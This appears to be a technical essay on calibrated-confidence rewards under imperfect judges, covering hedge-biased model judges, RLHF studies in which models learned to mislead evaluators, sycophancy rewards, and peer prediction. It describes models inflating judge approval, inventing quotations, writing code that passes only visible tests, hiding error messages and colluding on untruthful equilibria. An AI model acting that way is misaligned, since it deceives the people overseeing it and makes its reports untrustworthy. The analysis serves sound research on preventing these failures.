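A model that writes its own answers can also change b, the chance that the judge approves. RLCR's reward adds a point for correctness to a Brier score. An honest model's expected reward is p² when a program checks the answers and b² when a judge does. Suppose the model finds a more convincing way to present an answer, which raises b from 60% to 90%. Its expected reward rises from 0.36 to 0.81, although the answer is no better.

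A real improvement can earn less than this. With the judge who errs 10% of the time, increasing the chance of being right from 60% to 90% raises approval only from 58% to 82%, and the reward from 0.34 to 0.67.

A developer who computed the usual calibration statistics from the same judge's verdicts would not detect the problem. A model that always says 90% and wins the judge's approval 90% of the time would have an expected calibration error of zero, even if only 60% of its answers were right. Rewarding Doubt fixes the answer first and trains only the confidence, which removes most of the opportunity to persuade the judge.

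A further distortion arises if the judge can see the stated confidence. Suppose the chance of approval is 50% plus 0.3 times the stated confidence. Under RLCR's reward, the expected payment for stating q is

2q(0.5 + 0.3q) − q² = q − 0.4q²,

which rises all the way to q = 100%. Claiming certainty earns 0.60, although the judge then approves only 80% of the time. Saying 71%, the one figure that matches its own approval rate, earns 0.51. A developer can prevent this by deleting the number before the judge reads the answer. Hedges are harder to delete, because they are part of the sentence.

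### Model judges mark down hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) measures how much hedges affect a model judge's verdict. It uses 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing gave to factual questions, with human verdicts on whether each is right. GPT-4o wrote versions of each answer with an added hedge or strengthener, drawn from the 20 most common of each kind, and people corrected the wording. Five models then judged the answers. They were given the reference answer, so they only had to compare each answer with it.

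| Judge | Right answers approved: plain | With a hedge | Wrong answers approved: plain | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

These figures are for GPT-4's answers. The hedges had a smaller effect on New Bing's answers, where GPT-4o's approval of right answers fell only from 88.9% to 82.3%.

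A proper reward must score a wrong answer higher when the model hedges it. Four of the five judges rated hedged answers lower, whether right or wrong, so a model trained to maximize their approval should never hedge. GPT-4 Turbo rated hedged answers slightly higher in both cases, so a model trained to maximize its approval should always hedge. For all five judges, the wording that earns more approval doesn't depend on how likely the answer is to be right.

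In the same test, the judge also picks the better reply in 823 pairs, each with one right and one wrong reply to an instruction. GPT-4o picked the right reply 93.3% of the time when neither reply had a hedge, 88.3% when only the right one did, and 96.2% when only the wrong one did. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates imply that a hedge lowers the reward of a right reply by 0.61 and of a wrong reply by 0.60. For Llama 3 8B, the reductions are 1.3 and 1.6. The penalty is therefore about the same whether or not the doubt is justified.

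The penalty for hedging is also large enough to reverse the ranking of two models. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's replies to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time when hedges were added to GPT-4o's replies.

Some of the added hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", are close to refusals, and a judge could reasonably mark those down, but people did not. Nine annotators judged 100 of the factual answers, three for each version, and were 87.3% accurate on the plain answers and 87.0% on the hedged ones. They had the reference answers, which the annotators who marked down hedges in preference datasets usually lacked. The five model judges date from 2023 and 2024, and the larger ones generally changed their verdicts less often.

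Model judges also have trouble comparing answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four replies to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Its scores correlated with reference quality scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Many replies tied because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. A model trained on such scores could learn which kinds of question it usually answers well, but would learn much less about which of its answers to a given question are wrong. Asking GPT-5 to compare two replies directly cut ties from 60% of pairs to 4% and made its choices much more accurate.

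### Training against human approval

A judge's error rates can also rise during training, because the policy learns to write answers that the judge finds hard to fault. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In a reading task, a version of Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In a programming task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs. The team trained both models with PPO, using rewards meant to imitate human approval, then asked people whether the outputs were right. Readers had three minutes to check each answer, and programmers had ten minutes to check each program.

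| Task | Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model based on chatbot users' votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading | Reward model based on human ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so almost all the extra approval was undeserved. If RLCR's reward had used these verdicts, the reward for a typical wrong answer in the first row, with confidence reported honestly, would have risen from 0.22 to 0.49.

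The trained reading model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The trained coding model wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests. In one example, the new program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the old program passed 58% of the full set.

The evaluators also stated how confident they were, and after the model was trained they more often approved wrong reading answers with 100% confidence. But Wen and colleagues warn that their payment scheme was "not a proper scoring rule". In the programming task, a decision made with 100% confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if incorrect, one made with 75% confidence earned $4 or $2, and saying "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked would therefore expect $5 for claiming certainty, $3 for claiming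 75% confidence and $2 for honestly saying they were unsure.

### Faults in the training setup

Researchers who later reran the reading experiment from its published code found that both models had received too little information. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, although the average story has about 5,000, so the policy usually lacked the text it needed to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but no part of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. In the rerun, the trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

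The researchers then repeated the training that used chatbot users' votes, with a newer model that could read whole stories and reasoned before answering. This time accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the stories short again, accuracy was much lower but still did not fall as the reward rose, so the cuts alone may not explain the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retest the reward model based on ratings of arguments. The cuts were less severe in the programming task, where the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

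The original team replied that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They also said they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to read it. They still regard the deception as unintended.

The experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens when a judge can't see the facts, but weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. A reward model that can't see the story is like the third judge in the first table, whose approval doesn't depend on the truth, so the only way left to raise b is to be more convincing. In a control that fits this reading, Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, and the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

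### Rewarding agreement

Some judges approve whatever matches their own opinion. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B on a reward that works the same way. Each prompt contained a trivia question and a user's wrong answer, and asked whether the model agreed. Agreeing earned 1 point, contradicting the user lost 1 point, and any other reply earned 0.2. Words such as "definitely" earned up to 0.5 more. A model that knew the right answer would still earn the most by emphatically endorsing the wrong one.

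Training on the agreement reward hardly changed calibration. On 1,000 MMLU questions, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for a copy fine-tuned on correct answers, and 0.103 after training on the agreement reward. A difference as large as that between 0.097 and 0.103 would arise by chance about 38% of the time, so the study found no collapse, despite its title. After a standard correction fitted on separate questions, the model trained to agree had a lower ECE than the original (0.042 vs. 0.060).

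The test was also weak for this purpose. It measured the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D, not its stated confidence, and the questions included no user opinion for the model to agree with. Training also may not have gone far enough. Before training, the model corrected the user in two of three sampled replies, and it had only 750 training steps to unlearn this.

Sahoo proposes subtracting a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. This is the linear rule again, so it would encourage the overconfidence it is meant to prevent. It also requires known answers, as Sahoo acknowledges.

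### Judges who see only part of what happened

An assistant that searches the web or runs programs does much of its work out of sight, and people often rate only the final result. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes RLHF in this situation. In its model, a person sees some observations from two attempts, forms a belief about what happened in each, and chooses between them according to how good each seems. The choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. With unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value the person believes the attempt has, so the best policy under RLHF is the one that looks best to that person.

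Their main theorem covers cases in which the same events always produce the same observations. If a policy is optimal under RLHF but not in reality, and the truly best policy is not optimal under RLHF, then the first policy must have at least one of two faults when compared with the second:

- **Deceptive inflation:** people overestimate its results more, and it looks better to them.
- **Overjustification:** people underestimate its results less, but its real results are worse.

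In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrates both faults with a child told to clean the house. The child inflates the result by sweeping dirt under the couch, and overjustifies by carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents notice the work. This detour takes longer and blocks the television. Neither fault requires an intention to deceive, because trial and error is enough to discover what earns approval.

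In the paper's example, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. If the log is empty, the assistant may have skipped the installation or hidden a failure. Suppose, with invented values, that a visible failure is worth −5 points to the user, a hidden failure −6, and a skipped installation 0. A user who thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure values it at −0.6. To this user, hiding the failure looks 4.4 points better than showing it, although it is actually 1 point worse.

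When a model leaves a contradictory source out of its answer, the answer is more likely to be approved, and a strictly proper scoring rule based on that approval then rewards the model for stating higher confidence.

One remedy is to model what the person can see. Lang and colleagues show that developers who know exactly how people form their beliefs can sometimes infer what people value from their choices, but not always. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so developers can infer only the average value of the two possibilities. A reward that strongly favours suppressing errors would fit the data equally well. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that modelled the person's beliefs found it in three, once by luck.

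### Correcting for known errors

If a judge's error rates are known, a simpler correction can recover the true chance of being right. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, start from any strictly proper rule with payments f and g, and replace them with

(1 − e₀)·f(q) − e₁·g(q) if the judge approves,

(1 − e₁)·g(q) − e₀·f(q) if the judge rejects,

both divided by 1 − e₁ − e₀. Averaged over the judge's mistakes, the payment is exactly f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one.

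Here is the Brier score for an answer with a 90% chance of being right and a judge who errs 10% of the time both ways:

| | Says 82% | Says 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected: approved | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Uncorrected: rejected | −0.67 | −0.81 |
| Uncorrected: average | **−0.148** | −0.154 |
| Corrected: approved | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Corrected: rejected | −0.75 | −0.91 |
| Corrected: average | −0.096 | **−0.090** |

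The correction makes the honest 90% the best report again, but it also makes the rewards noisier, because it multiplies the gap between the rewards for approval and rejection by 1/(1 − e₁ − e₀), which is 1.25 here. For a judge who rejects 20% of right answers and approves 70% of wrong ones, the factor is 10. If the two error rates add up to 1, the verdict contains no information and no correction is possible.

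The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same for every answer and don't change during training. If the model learns to persuade the judge, a correction based on the old rates increases the gain from persuasion. For example, if persuasion raises the chance of approval from 60% to 90%, a correction for 10% errors converts these figures to 62.5% and 100% chances of being right. Under RLCR's reward, the highest expected reward then rises from 0.39 to 1.00, a larger increase than without the correction.

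### Estimating errors from agreement

Liu and Chen also show how to estimate error rates without an answer key, by having three judges assess each answer. Suppose 70% of answers are right, and each judge rejects 10% of the right answers and approves 10% of the wrong ones. One judge then approves 66% of answers, two given judges both approve 57%, and all three approve 51%. Only one pair of error rates fits these three figures. The method doesn't require knowing the exact share of right answers, only whether it is above or below one half. Without knowing that, we couldn't distinguish honest judges from judges who always reversed their verdicts.

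*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes this method and another that builds a stand-in for the truth from other people's forecasts, then scores each forecast directly against it with a proper rule. *Replication Markets* (2020) proposes this kind of scoring for predictions about whether scientific findings would replicate, since nobody reruns most studies.

The estimate depends on judges making their mistakes independently. Three copies of one model that make identical mistakes would all approve the same 66% of answers, so the formula would give an error rate of zero and estimate that 66% of answers are right. Model judges that all mark down hedged answers, or are all misled by the same argument, would partly have this problem.

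### Peer prediction

Peer prediction does without verdicts and pays each participant according to how their report relates to the reports of others. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, the predictor, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without and then with a second participant's answer to consult. The second participant earns

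ln(probability with its answer) − ln(probability without it).

A participant earns 0.92 if its answer raises the predictor's probability for the other participant's answer from 20% to 50%, and loses 0.69 if its answer lowers that probability from 20% to 10%. The predictor earns a log score for its forecasts, which needs no answer key because the forecasts are checked against the other participant's answer.

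The idea is that informed answers help predict other answers. Someone who can solve a problem can often predict the mistakes others will make, but someone who can't solve it has more trouble predicting a correct answer. If all the models share beliefs about how their answers are related, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning no model gains by lying while the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering is still approximately an equilibrium when the models' beliefs differ, provided the pool of models is large and varied.

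Honesty is an equilibrium, but so is every model always writing "yes". The predictor then expects "yes" with or without help, so everyone scores zero, and no participant can do better by changing its answer alone. Honest answers score higher than this, but Liu and Chen note that even the best of these schemes have another equilibrium with rewards as high as honesty's. They also cite experiments in which people settled on untruthful equilibria more often than on the truthful one. The risk of this may be greater for language models, because if copies of one policy fill every role, each training step changes all of them together. The theorems cover only a participant who deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

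The results so far are encouraging. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then used DPO to train it on pairs of answers with high and low peer prediction scores. The questions came from 85 subjects, and the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Training on these pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy and did better than training on a 7-billion-parameter judge's verdicts. In separate tests, model judges were worse than chance at detecting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the predictor.

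These experiments tested whether answers were truthful, not whether stated confidence was calibrated. The reward also depends on what models believe, so a misconception that most participants share could score as high as a fact.

### Checking a sample later

Developers can also have experts check some of the answers properly, after the event. Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few expensive checks of everything that happened with many cheap, partial ones. A reward can combine the two without inheriting the cheap judge's bias. Suppose experts check a random share s of the answers. Every answer first earns the score S(judge) that a proper rule gives it on the cheap verdict. Each checked answer also earns

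(S(experts) − S(judge)) / s.

The two parts of the reward add up to S(experts) on average, however biased the judge is, so the report with the highest average reward is the probability that the experts will approve. A more accurate judge makes the reward less noisy but doesn't change which report is best.

Persuading the judge no longer raises a model's average reward. Suppose experts check 10% of answers, and a model states a wrong answer with 100% confidence and persuades the judge to approve it. Under RLCR's reward, the model gets 1 if experts don't check the answer and 1 − 2/0.1 = −19 if they do. Its average reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 19 = −1, the same as if experts had checked every answer.

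Such large and rare penalties make training unstable, and checking fewer answers makes them larger. Experts must also check answers chosen at random, because if they looked only at answers that seemed doubtful, they would miss the most persuasive errors. Careful checking is also slow, and by the time experts finish, the policy may have changed so much that it no longer produces answers like the one they checked.
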